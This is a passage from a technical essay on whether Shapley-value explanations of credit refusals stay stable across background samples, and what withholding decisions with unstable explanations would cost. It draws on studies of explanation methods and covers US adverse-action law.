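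Accepted applicants are still a varied group, and someone with new accounts and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with home-owners who have had their accounts for decades. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that a refused person wants a comparison with similar people who were accepted. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, therefore builds a separate background for each applicant, which in their experiments consists of the 100 nearest training cases with the opposite prediction. In one of their examples, a feature counts in the applicant's favour when the background is the whole training set, but is the main reason for refusal when the background is similar accepted cases.

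Counterfactual SHAP was tested by simulating applicants who act on their explanations. Each applicant changed only the few features that did the most harm, and kept going until the model reversed its decision. The test measured how far the features had to move, in percentiles of the training data. On two credit datasets and one about wine quality, Counterfactual SHAP led to a reversal with smaller changes more often than three versions of SHAP with a general background did. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because Counterfactual SHAP also gave each applicant a direction for each feature, based on the similar cases, while the other versions had to use one general direction for everybody. Some of the advantage may come from these individual directions and not from the background.

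*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses simulated credit records to compare two ways of choosing the references for a refusal. Both use 50 applicants who only just passed. The score-band policy picks them at random, and the proximity policy picks those whom the model's decision trees treat most like the refused applicant. The features form six groups, such as late payments and revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts). Switching policies changed the leading group for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the same references but replacing the fitted model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only 7%. Some of the 32% is probably sampling noise, since 50 random references is a small sample.

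The reasons changed almost completely for one applicant, who had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. The attributions are in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.

| | Random references (score band) | Similar references (proximity) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
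| References with an account at least 30 days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Attribution of the age of the credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total of all six groups | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so revolving credit could explain hardly any of the difference. The similar references had all paid late too, which left less for late payments to explain. This case is extreme because the applicant had the largest relevant shift in the simulation. Both columns are exact for their own references and add up correctly. US guidance to creditors describes comparisons with applicants who barely passed and with all applicants, so it doesn't select a single population either.

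The choice of policy changed the leading group for about a third of the refused applicants, but the average attributions hide most of this effect. Over all refused applicants, the mean for late payments was 0.85 with random references and 0.74 with similar ones, while the mean for revolving credit was 0.42 with random references and 0.46 with similar ones. A lender who checked only these averages might think the choice of policy hardly mattered.

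The proximity policy and Counterfactual SHAP would also pass a redraw test easily, because a search for the most similar cases finds the same ones as long as the model and the pool of candidates don't change. Random references vary from draw to draw, so a stability requirement would favour similar references whether or not they suit the question. For a fair test, the lender would have to redraw the pool that the software searches.

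It is also unclear how much a well-chosen comparison helps the people who read it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they filled in missing features. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions compared with no explanation. Three versions clearly raised their confidence. One of these used counterfactual cases and multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.55. A version that selected reference cases by the model's output, much as a comparison with accepted applicants does, was among those that participants most often found confusing.

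These participants had to judge whether a case was risky, while a refused applicant wants to know what went wrong and may find a comparison with accepted applicants more useful than an analyst would. But the increase in confidence is a concern for the referral rule, because a reviewer may trust an explanation more without making better decisions.

### Repeatable explanations that miss the target

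Suppose that the lender has settled on a reference distribution, so that there is one target attribution $\phi_i$ for each feature. The average squared error of an estimate $\hat\phi_i$ then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i]-\phi_i\bigr)^2$$

The variance is the scatter between runs, and the second term is the squared bias, which comes from the error that every run shares. Redrawing the background sample measures only the scatter. With random background samples and exact coalitions, the bias is zero, so close agreement between independent runs is evidence that they are near the target. This inference fails for methods that reduce the scatter by introducing bias.

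One such method is K-Means, which sorts the training cases into clusters and uses one summary row for each. In the version Hwang and colleagues tested, each value in a summary row is the cluster's mean, rounded to the nearest value that occurs in the data, and larger clusters get more weight. A summary row need not match any real borrower. With 100 summary rows, the explanations varied little between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of them, depending on the model, exceeded the top-3 threshold when compared with the explanation from the full training set. If the full training set is the standard, most borrowers therefore got at least one wrong reason out of three.

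The decision tree shows the contrast best:

| Background of 100 rows | Explanations with a different top three from the full training set |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 6% |
| Compress Then Explain | 16% |
| K-Means | 89% |

A lender who chose among these methods by stability alone would pick the one furthest from the full training set. Coalition sampling played no part for this dataset. The figures for the neural networks are less reliable because the networks' output, unlike the decision tree's, sometimes differed between the runs being compared.

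A summary row can misrepresent the average risk of its cluster. Suppose a model gives borrowers a risk of 0.05 if they have never paid late and 0.45 otherwise. In a cluster of ten borrowers, seven have no late payments and three have two each. The mean is 0.6 late payments, which rounds to one, so the summary row has a risk of 0.45. The ten borrowers' average risk is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.17. For an applicant who has paid late, late payments should therefore get an attribution of 0.45 − 0.17 = 0.28, but with the summary row they get zero. They will get zero again if the clustering finds the same ten borrowers again. Decision trees have many jumps like the one from 0.05 to 0.45, which may be why K-Means did so badly with them, though Hwang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

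They avoid calling the difference an error. A different background defines different coalition values and therefore a different target, so a K-Means explanation may be a good estimate of its own target but a poor estimate of the target for the full training set. This is mathematically right, and the same point applies to the Lending Club refusal, where both columns are correct for their own populations.

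Still, the two cases don't seem equally defensible. A borrower will understand being compared with the people the lender accepted. It is much harder to think of anyone who wants to know how they differ from 100 composite borrowers, some of whom could not exist. Lenders use K-Means to save computation. If the summary is meant to stand in for the training set, any difference between the two is an error. A lender who uses summary rows could check them by also explaining a sample of refusals with the full training set, which takes far less computation than doing so for everyone.

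Trained explainers raise the same problem. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the attributions directly, so that explanations take milliseconds. Such a model always gives the same explanation for the same case. They compared its output with long Kernel SHAP computations. The version that fills in missing features as Kernel SHAP does agreed with those computations on the leading feature in 80% of cases on average, while the counterfactual version agreed in only 53%. The long computations are estimates too, so not every disagreement is an error by the trained model. But a redraw test could not detect any of the disagreements, because the trained model draws no background sample when it explains a case.

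The easiest way to get a repeatable explanation is to fix the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. For applicant 187, five seeds gave five different sets of top three reasons, but a lender who fixed any one seed would get the same three reasons every time. Fixing the seed is good practice because an auditor can then reproduce the reasons in a letter, but it doesn't show whether those reasons are stable. The lender can learn that only by trying other seeds.

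### When the exact answer misleads

Even an attribution with no sampling error can give a false impression of the model. Merrick and Taly show this with a second version of their model for hiring movers, which recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how well they lift. The population is 10% women who lift poorly, 40% men who lift poorly and 50% men who lift well, with no women who lift well.

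Consider a man who lifts well. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP values is conditional, so it fills in missing features only from people who match on the known ones, while Kernel SHAP uses everyone. The two methods agree except when only lifting ability is known:

| What is known | Average output, conditional | Average output, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| sex | 1 | 1 |
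| lifting ability | 1 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Everyone who lifts well is a man, so under the conditional method, learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Whichever of sex and lifting ability comes first adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each 0.05. Kernel SHAP gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0. The conditional attributions are exact, and no redraw would change them, but they make the model appear to rely equally on sex and lifting ability when it uses only sex. Merrick and Taly note how misleading this would be for someone checking whether the model is fair.

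The conditional method distorts the explanation less for a woman whom the model rejects. By the same arithmetic, it gives sex −0.85 and lifting ability −0.05. A letter that gave only the main reason would correctly name sex, but one that gave two reasons would also cite poor lifting ability, which had no effect on the decision.

The conditional method identifies which facts about a person help predict the model's output, and in this population lifting ability is one of them. Knowing this can be useful for forecasting what the model will do, but a reason for a decision should be something the model used.

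To compute the 0.9 for lifting ability, Kernel SHAP has to run the model on women who lift well, and the population contains none. This does no harm with such a simple rule, but a model trained on real data may give almost any output for a kind of person missing from that data, and the attributions will include those outputs. In credit data, for example, the share of a credit limit in use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three numbers alone creates a record that no applicant could have. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* avoids this by replacing all three together, but its result then covers revolving credit as a whole and doesn't show whether the letter should mention a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the available credit.

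Averaging can mislead as well. In the earlier bike-rental example, the hour of the day had a mean attribution close to zero because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. The person in the census data with the low predicted chance of a high income is a similar case. This person had many years of education, yet education had an attribution of only −0.01. Merrick and Taly sorted the reference cases into five groups:

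| Share of reference cases | Average prediction for the group | Attribution of education |
|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 |
| All | 0.24 | −0.01 |

Education raised the prediction compared with more than a quarter of the reference cases and lowered it compared with about a sixth, in a few cases by a lot. It may be one of the main reasons the model ranks someone below people with good prospects, even though the overall figure of −0.01 suggests that it hardly mattered.

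A larger background makes this harder to notice. The differences between the five groups alone give the attributions for education a standard deviation of about 0.09. With 100 background cases, the standard error is therefore at least 0.009, about as large as the mean itself, so education would sometimes appear to help in one run and hurt in another. That inconsistency would at least prompt someone to look more closely. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.001 and every run gives the same small mean. The attributions against individual reference cases are as spread out as before, but the redraw test no longer reveals this. Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the individual attributions, or at least checking their variance and interquartile range, before relying on the mean. A lender who already computes these attributions for a confidence interval can do this without computing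 any more.

### When the lender chooses the comparison

So far we have assumed that the lender wants to give the applicant the most accurate reasons available. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) questions this assumption. When a company debugs its own model, or builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it, everyone benefits from a good explanation. But an applicant who is refused a loan may want to contest the decision, and the lender would prefer reasons that are hard to contest. The lender also chooses the model, the explanation method and the reference data.

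One paper finds no clear criteria for choosing reference data in a field such as lending. Its toy example, with two groups of people, explains the same prediction twice, first using the person's own group as the reference and then using everybody. Nearly all of the attribution moves from one feature to the other. Whoever picks the reference data can therefore influence the stated reasons, and the explanation may still be perfectly stable.

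Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so even an examiner with access to the source code and the training data could not say which explanation is correct. The examiner could check only whether the explanation was implemented sensibly and whether it is consistent with itself and with the model. A redraw test is one of these consistency checks. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups.

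The argument about reference data is convincing when the lender chooses the method and the population, but much weaker when someone else specifies them. If a regulator required Kernel SHAP with last year's accepted applicants as the reference distribution, each refusal would have one target attribution, which an examiner with the data could recompute. The regulator's choice would still be debatable, as the two reference policies for credit refusals show, but the lender could no longer tailor the method or population to its own interests. For methods that select similar cases for each applicant, the regulator would also have to specify how to select them, including the similarity measure and the number of cases.

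If a stability requirement leaves the reference distribution open, two lenders with the same model could choose different populations, give the same applicant different reasons for refusal, and both pass. The requirement should therefore name the population, and the refusal letter should tell the applicant which comparison it makes. Direct tests of the decisions would still be necessary. For example, counting the mover model's recommendations by sex would be enough to show that it accepts every man and rejects every woman.

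## How many sound decisions would be withheld?

A prediction can be right even when its explanation changes from run to run, so a lender who withholds every decision with an unstable explanation will withhold sound decisions along with unsound ones. The number of sound decisions withheld depends on how often explanations are unstable, and on whether they are unstable more often when the prediction is wrong.

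Machine-learning researchers call the practice of withholding some decisions selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a system that withholds a decision when it is likely to be wrong, then passes the case to a human expert or a more powerful model, or collects more data. Such systems usually withhold a decision because the prediction is uncertain. A stability requirement would withhold it because the explanation changes with the background sample, and it isn't obvious that this also catches wrong predictions.

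### Counting the cost

Coverage is the share of decisions that the lender still issues automatically. The share of withheld decisions that are correct also matters. A decision is correct if the prediction matches what later happens, for example if the model predicts that the borrower will repay and the borrower does.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions, of which 92% are correct, and 40% of the explanations fail the test. The lender then withholds 4,000 decisions, so coverage is 60%. The number of sound decisions withheld depends on how many of the 800 wrong decisions are among those 4,000.

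| Share of wrong decisions caught | Wrong decisions withheld | Correct decisions withheld | Correct share of those withheld | Accuracy of the 6,000 issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 3,840 | 96% | 89.3% |
| 40% (instability unrelated to error) | 320 | 3,680 | 92% | 92% |
| 60% | 480 | 3,520 | 88% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 800 | 3,200 | 80% | 100% |

If $e$ is the error rate, $w$ the share withheld and $r$ the share of errors caught, the last two columns are

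$$1-\frac{e\,r}{w}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{e\,(1-r)}{1-w}$$

Accuracy improves only if $r$ is larger than $w$, so the test must catch more errors than withholding the same number of decisions at random would. The lender withholds 4,000 decisions, but only 800 decisions in total are wrong, so even a test that caught every error would withhold 3,200 correct ones. Most withheld decisions must be correct whenever explanations fail the test much more often than predictions are wrong.

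A person can still make a withheld decision, but review reduces errors only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on the same cases. They would need to be right more than 92% of the time if instability is unrelated to error, and more than 88% of the time if the test catches 60% of the errors. If they are right 90% of the time, they make 400 mistakes in 4,000 reviews. The total number of wrong decisions then rises from 800 to 880 if instability is unrelated to error, but falls to 720 if the test catches 60% of the errors.

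At 30 dollars per review, the 4,000 reviews cost 120,000 dollars. This works out to 375 dollars for each wrong decision that reaches a reviewer if instability is unrelated to error, and 250 dollars if the test flags 60% of wrong decisions. By Chow's rule, if reviewers make no mistakes, the reviews would be worth their cost only if a wrong decision did more damage than the corresponding amount.

### Applying a rule to real borrowers

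Hwang and colleagues found that the leading feature varied across five runs for 67.7% of 9,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset. A lender who required the same leading feature in all five runs would therefore withhold about 6,090 decisions, although no prediction had changed. The same rule would withhold only about a tenth of the decisions on German Credit and Diabetes.

Most of the 6,090 withheld decisions are probably correct. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in this dataset had serious payment difficulties, so a model that predicted no difficulties for anyone would be wrong about 600 times. If the lender's model makes that many errors and all of them are among the withheld decisions, about 5,490 of those decisions are still correct. If instability is unrelated to error, about 5,680 are correct. A lender who refuses many people to avoid a few defaults would make more errors, so fewer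 of the withheld decisions would be correct.

The number withheld also depends on settings unrelated to the quality of the decisions. A rule that compared only two runs would withhold about 3,860 decisions instead of 6,090. If the two runs had to agree on the top three features, the lender would withhold about 4,410 decisions with 100 background cases and about 1,710 with 1,600. Using the smaller sample to save computation would therefore make about 2,700 more people wait for a decision.

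Many of the borrowers who fail are not close to passing, so allowing one of the five runs to differ would still leave many decisions withheld. For each borrower, Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the largest average attribution over the five runs. That feature ranked first in 70.2% of all runs. Since it ranked first in every run for the borrowers who pass, it must have ranked first in an average of only 2.8 of five runs for those who fail.

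Applying the rule only to refusals would help more, since accepted applicants don't need reasons for a refusal. If the lender refused the riskiest tenth of the 9,000 borrowers, it could withhold at most 900 decisions.

Requiring fewer reasons can cause more decisions to be withheld. Conti and colleagues measured how often the top features in a LIME explanation were clearly separate from the rest on Churn, a dataset about customers leaving a company. About 60% of cases passed with six features, but only about 30% with four. A group is easy to separate when there is a large gap just below it, and on this dataset the gap seems to come after the sixth feature more often than after the fourth. At these rates, a rule requiring four reasons would withhold about 7,000 of 10,000 such decisions, and one requiring six would withhold about 4,000.

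### A stability rule for job interviews

These counts don't show how many of the withheld decisions were right. The nearest measurement comes from *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), a synthetic study of job interviews. Alsayed used a language model to write 540 answers to interview questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Each answer came in three wordings meant to have the same content. An automated evaluator judged each answer, and fixed rules turned its judgements into a recommendation to advance the candidate, not advance them, or defer.

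Alsayed then added a stability rule. If a separate check had classed the three wordings as equivalent, the system deferred all three unless they all received the same firm recommendation, either to advance or not to advance. Alsayed compared the recommendations with reference judgements on two sets of 216 answers each.

| | Validation set | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|
| Firm recommendations before the stability rule | 192 | 195 |
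| Recommendations that disagreed with the reference | 26 | 8 |
| Recommendations withheld under the rule | 26 | 11 |
| Withheld recommendations that had agreed with the reference | 15 | 10 |
| Withheld recommendations that had disagreed | 11 | 1 |
| Disagreement rate before and after the rule | 13.5%, 9.0% | 4.1%, 3.8% |

In the validation set, the rule withheld 14% of the recommendations and caught 42% of the disagreements, three times as many as expected by chance. In the test set, it withheld 11 recommendations, ten of which agreed with the reference. It caught one of the eight disagreements, and withholding 11 recommendations at random would catch at least one about 38% of the time. The test set therefore provides hardly any evidence that the rule picked out errors, though with only eight disagreements it could not have provided much.

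The ten recommendations that agreed with the reference came from five groups of three answers. In each group, the system recommended advancing the candidate for two of the wordings and deferred on the third, while the reference was to advance in all three cases. The system therefore never gave contradictory recommendations about these candidates, but the rule required unanimity, so one deferral held back two favourable recommendations. A rule that accepted two out of three would have let all ten through.

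The references are a weak standard of correctness. AI systems helped to prepare them, and the same family of models wrote the answers and most of the reference annotations. There were no real applicants or hiring outcomes.

The study also tested rewording rather than background redraws, so its results probably overstate how well a redraw test would work. If two equivalent wordings lead to different recommendations, at least one recommendation must be wrong. A new background can't change the prediction, so a failed redraw test is weaker evidence about whether the prediction is right.

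### Are unstable explanations a sign of wrong predictions?

Unstable explanations and errors could still coincide if both are more common in difficult cases. A well-calibrated model is wrong about half the time when it gives a probability of 0.5, but only 5% of the time when it gives 0.95. A redraw test would therefore catch more errors than chance wherever uncertain predictions have less stable explanations, as Hwang and colleagues generally found. It might do worse than chance on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where several models showed the reverse pattern.

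Even where the usual pattern holds, the gain may be small. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are uncertain and contain 400 of the 800 errors. The other 9,000 are confident and contain the remaining 400. Explanations fail the test for 60% of the uncertain decisions and 38% of the confident ones, so the lender withholds about 4,000 in total.

| Rule | Decisions withheld | Wrong decisions caught | Correct decisions withheld |
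|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold if the explanation is unstable | 4,000 | 390 | 3,610 |
| Withhold if the prediction is uncertain | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The stability rule raises accuracy from 92% to about 93.2%. Withholding the uncertain predictions instead catches slightly more errors and holds back only a sixth as many correct decisions. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lender who mainly wants fewer wrong decisions should look at the model's confidence first. The case for the stability test would have to rest on the quality of the reasons given for decisions.

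There is some evidence that explanations are less robust where errors are more likely. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when cases with similar features have different outcomes, so that no model could predict them all correctly. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has seen too little data of the relevant kind. They measured how sharply an explanation changes between a case $x$ and nearby cases $x'$:

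$$L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for $x$. The value of $L$ tended to be larger where aleatoric uncertainty was higher, so attributions were less robust in regions where the model is bound to make more mistakes. However, $L$ measures sensitivity to the input, not to the background sample.

Zhu and colleagues also propose different responses. Where outcomes overlap, they would give the person a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case with a different outcome. Where the model has too little data, they would reject the explanation but not necessarily the decision. Neither response requires withholding a sound decision because its feature attributions are poor.

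In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) come closer to this question by repeating the explanation for the same case and model. For most cases, the explanation varied less than it did at the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the model switches from one verdict to the other. Predictions are least certain at the boundary, so this too suggests a link between instability and error.

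Madaan and colleagues found that explanations varied most when several points on the boundary were almost equally close to the case, because different runs then picked up different parts of the boundary. They identified this, rather than closeness to the boundary, as the main cause of instability, and it can happen a long way from the boundary. For example, a refused applicant might have needed either far more savings or a much shorter loan, with the two changes about equally large. The explanation could then switch between savings and loan length even though the refusal is clearly right by the model's standards. The researchers developed this account mainly for LIME, but a test based on it also predicted fairly well which Kernel SHAP explanations would be stable.

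They also counted stable cases among 1,000 points drawn from across the range of each dataset's features. For Kernel SHAP, about 57% of the points were stable on a diabetes dataset and about 27% on a synthetic dataset with 100 features, so a lender who required stability by these standards would withhold about 43% and 73% of decisions. However, the cut-off for disagreement between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for the diabetes data and 0.2 for the synthetic data, so even more of the synthetic cases would fail under the stricter cut-off. Many of the points may also not resemble real people, and the reruns don't separate the effect of the background from other randomness.

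Some tests, by design, cannot detect a disputed verdict. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score based on how well explanations agree across several models that all make the same prediction. If the score is above 0.7, the organisation can report the explanation with confidence, and if it is below 0.5, a person reviews the case. In every case sent for review, the models therefore agree on the verdict and differ only on the reasons. Their agreement is, if anything, mild evidence that the verdict is right.

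A lender can check the link between instability and error by running the stability test on past cases with known outcomes and comparing the error rates of stable and unstable cases. If the test catches 60% of errors, as in the first example, the error rate is 12% among unstable cases and 5.3% among stable ones. With 1,000 past cases, the lender would detect a difference of this size about 95% of the time. At the speed Hwang and colleagues report, running each case five times would take about 13 hours in total.

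Refusals are harder to check because the lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Past cases therefore mostly show whether unstable explanations accompany wrong acceptances. Unless the lender occasionally accepts applicants whom the model would refuse, it cannot directly count the sound refusals that a stability requirement would withhold.

### Rejecting predictions with poor explanations

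Stradiotti and colleagues' system, REX, withholds a prediction when the quality score of its explanation is too low. They tested it on five datasets: synthetic records of breast-cancer patients, recordings of people asleep or awake, descriptions of celebrity photographs, census data on income, and records of criminal defendants. They counted an explanation as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful, among the 10% least stable, or implausible. A plausible explanation used features that experts consider relevant or avoided ones that should play no part, such as race. By this definition, between 27% and 60% of explanations were poor.

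The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen poor one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. REX had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.99 on the five datasets. The model's confidence in its prediction was a much weaker guide, with an AUROC of 0.62 on the cancer data, 0.58 on the income data and 0.24 on the sleep data, where more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

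Stability alone also did badly in most cases. On the sleep data it scored 0.57, compared with 0.77 for REX. Stradiotti and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 20% least faithful and 20% least stable explanations counted as poor:

| Basis for rejection | Breast cancer | Sleep | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability alone | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness alone | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
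| Plausibility alone | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Confidence in the prediction | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| REX | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Stability was the best single criterion on the photographs. When only the worst 5% counted as poor, it scored 0.52 on the cancer data, 0.50 on the sleep data and 0.67 on the income data.

Stability did surprisingly poorly, given that it was part of the definition of a good explanation, but that definition also limits how well it could do. On the sleep data in the main experiment, 60% of the explanations were poor, but only 10% of all explanations were poor because of instability. If the other faults are unrelated to stability, even a perfect stability ranking would find a sixth of the poor explanations and do no better than chance on the rest, for a score of about 0.58. The measured score was 0.57, which shows that most poor explanations had other faults, not that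 the stability test worked badly.

This doesn't explain the score on the cancer data. With the 20% cut-off, a perfect stability ranking should score at least 0.60 if the other faults are unrelated to stability, but the measured score was 0.50. Either the system was bad at recognising unstable explanations in this data, or the stable ones had more of the other faults.

An earlier version of the study, which used eight datasets, avoided the overlap between the test and the labels by leaving stability out of the definition of a poor explanation. An explanation counted as poor if it correlated only weakly with a second model's explanation. The proposed system left about 24% fewer poor explanations among the issued predictions than rejecting on stability alone, and about 31% fewer than rejecting at random. These figures imply that rejecting on stability alone left only about 9% fewer than rejecting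 at random.

Stradiotti and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a football shot would result in a goal, using five features such as the distance to the goal. They recruited 175 people who watch and play football to rate 1,050 explanations of its predictions, with five ratings for each. The raters scored the prediction separately from how well the explanation matched the one they would have given. Removing careless raters and explanations on which raters strongly disagreed left 718 explanations. The model's confidence scored 0.46 at separating the explanations people found good from those they found poor, slightly worse than chance. The earlier version of the method, which was trained on such ratings, scored only 0.63.

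Predictive accuracy was not the aim of this work, and the AUROC scores don't show how many correct predictions the system would withhold, but the photograph results allow a rough lower limit. The model's average accuracy over the two classes was 93%. If its overall accuracy was similar, it made about 140 errors in 2,000 cases. A third of the explanations, about 660, were poor. Even if all the errors were among those cases, a system that withheld exactly those cases would withhold at least 520 correct predictions.

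The system could withhold even more sound decisions, because Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that it withholds as many predictions as there are poor explanations in the training data. On the sleep data, it would then withhold 60% of its predictions.

Stradiotti and colleagues measured stability by computing ten explanations for each case and averaging the correlations between them. The background was fixed, so the variation came from the choice of coalitions, and Kernel SHAP was limited to 100 of them.

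### Who would wait longer?

A stability requirement could affect some groups more than others. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that systems that abstain when they lack confidence have a disparate impact on small subgroups. A model trained on few examples of a group makes less certain estimates for its members, so it abstains on them more often. The paper proposes settling such cases by consistency with the larger groups the person also belongs to, and abstaining only when the data contradict both possible predictions.

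That concern is about confidence in predictions and may not apply to background redraws. In a linear model, redraws matter most for applicants close to the average, so the test could fail typical applicants more often than unusual ones. On Give Me Some Credit, the test may fail many of the safest borrowers, whose attributions are all small. With a more complicated model, either group could fail more often, so a lender would have to measure the failure rates.

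An overall rate can hide large differences between groups. If a lender withholds 38% of decisions for a group of 9,000 people and 58% for a group of 1,000, the overall rate is 40%. Small datasets can't reliably show such differences. On German Credit, only 16 applicants fail the rule requiring five matching leading features, too few to compare groups reliably.

Withholding a decision gives the applicant another chance if it was a refusal, but only makes them wait if it was an approval. In Alsayed's test set, all ten withheld recommendations that agreed with the reference were favourable to the candidate. A lender should therefore count withheld approvals and withheld refusals separately for each group.

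## Do laws on automated decisions require stable reasons?

US and EU law require reasons or explanations for many automated decisions, but neither explicitly requires the reasons to stay the same when the software redraws the background sample. US credit law comes closer because a lender must accurately state the main reasons for a refusal. EU law gives people a right to understand and challenge the decision, which a lender may be able to satisfy without ranking features. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on reasons that vary between runs, so whether these laws allow them is a matter of interpretation.

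### The duty to give principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, lenders' duty to give reasons dates from 1976 amendments. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants would learn where they fell short or spot errors in their records.

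The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, describes the procedure in its manual for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026). A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on the regulation, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant might not see, such as the age of a car. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. There is no fixed number of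 reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The comments don't require any one method for selecting the reasons. They describe two acceptable methods, both of which select the factors where the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

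For a scorecard, which simply adds up points for each factor, these methods rank factors just as Shapley values would. If $g_i(x_i)$ is the applicant's points on factor $i$ and $\bar g_i$ is the average, the shortfall is

$$\bar g_i-g_i(x_i)$$

This is the factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed, because a low score is bad for the applicant. The official methods therefore depend on a sample too. Suppose an applicant falls 15 points below the average on length of employment and 14.6 points below it on savings, and that points on each factor vary independently with a standard deviation of 10. If the averages come from 100 applicants, the difference between the two shortfalls has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the two factors would be ranked in the wrong order about 39% of the time. With 10,000 applicants, the ranking would be wrong about 0.2% of the time.

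The comments set no minimum sample size, and a lender may calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it. A lender that updates them every year could give two identical applicants different reasons in different years. This makes it hard to read a strict stability requirement into Regulation B, although updating the averages for all applicants at once differs from drawing a new sample for each letter.

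### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In its guidance on how these duties apply to machine learning, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. A lender whose reasons change completely between runs would struggle to do that, but the footnote did not mention repeated runs.

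In a second circular, issued in 2023, the CFPB told lenders that in many circumstances they could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. At the time, the Bureau considered guidance generally non-binding and said it creates no substantive rights, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) explains. By the same reasoning, withdrawing guidance does not remove a duty that comes from the statute and the regulation.

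In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even if nobody intended them. The amendments did not change the duty to give reasons, and the examiners' manual of July 2026 restates it. Liput (2026), in the trade-press column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a new Circular 2026-03 on complex algorithms in May 2026. Liput may have confused it with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and message. Either way, a lender that uses a neural network has the same duty to give reasons as one that uses a scorecard.

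### From Shapley values to a refusal letter

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have published a procedure for deriving the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a refused application $x^D$ and choose a reference point $x^A$ that the model would accept. They then divide the difference between the two among the features:

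$$f(x^D)-f(x^A)=\sum_k E_k$$

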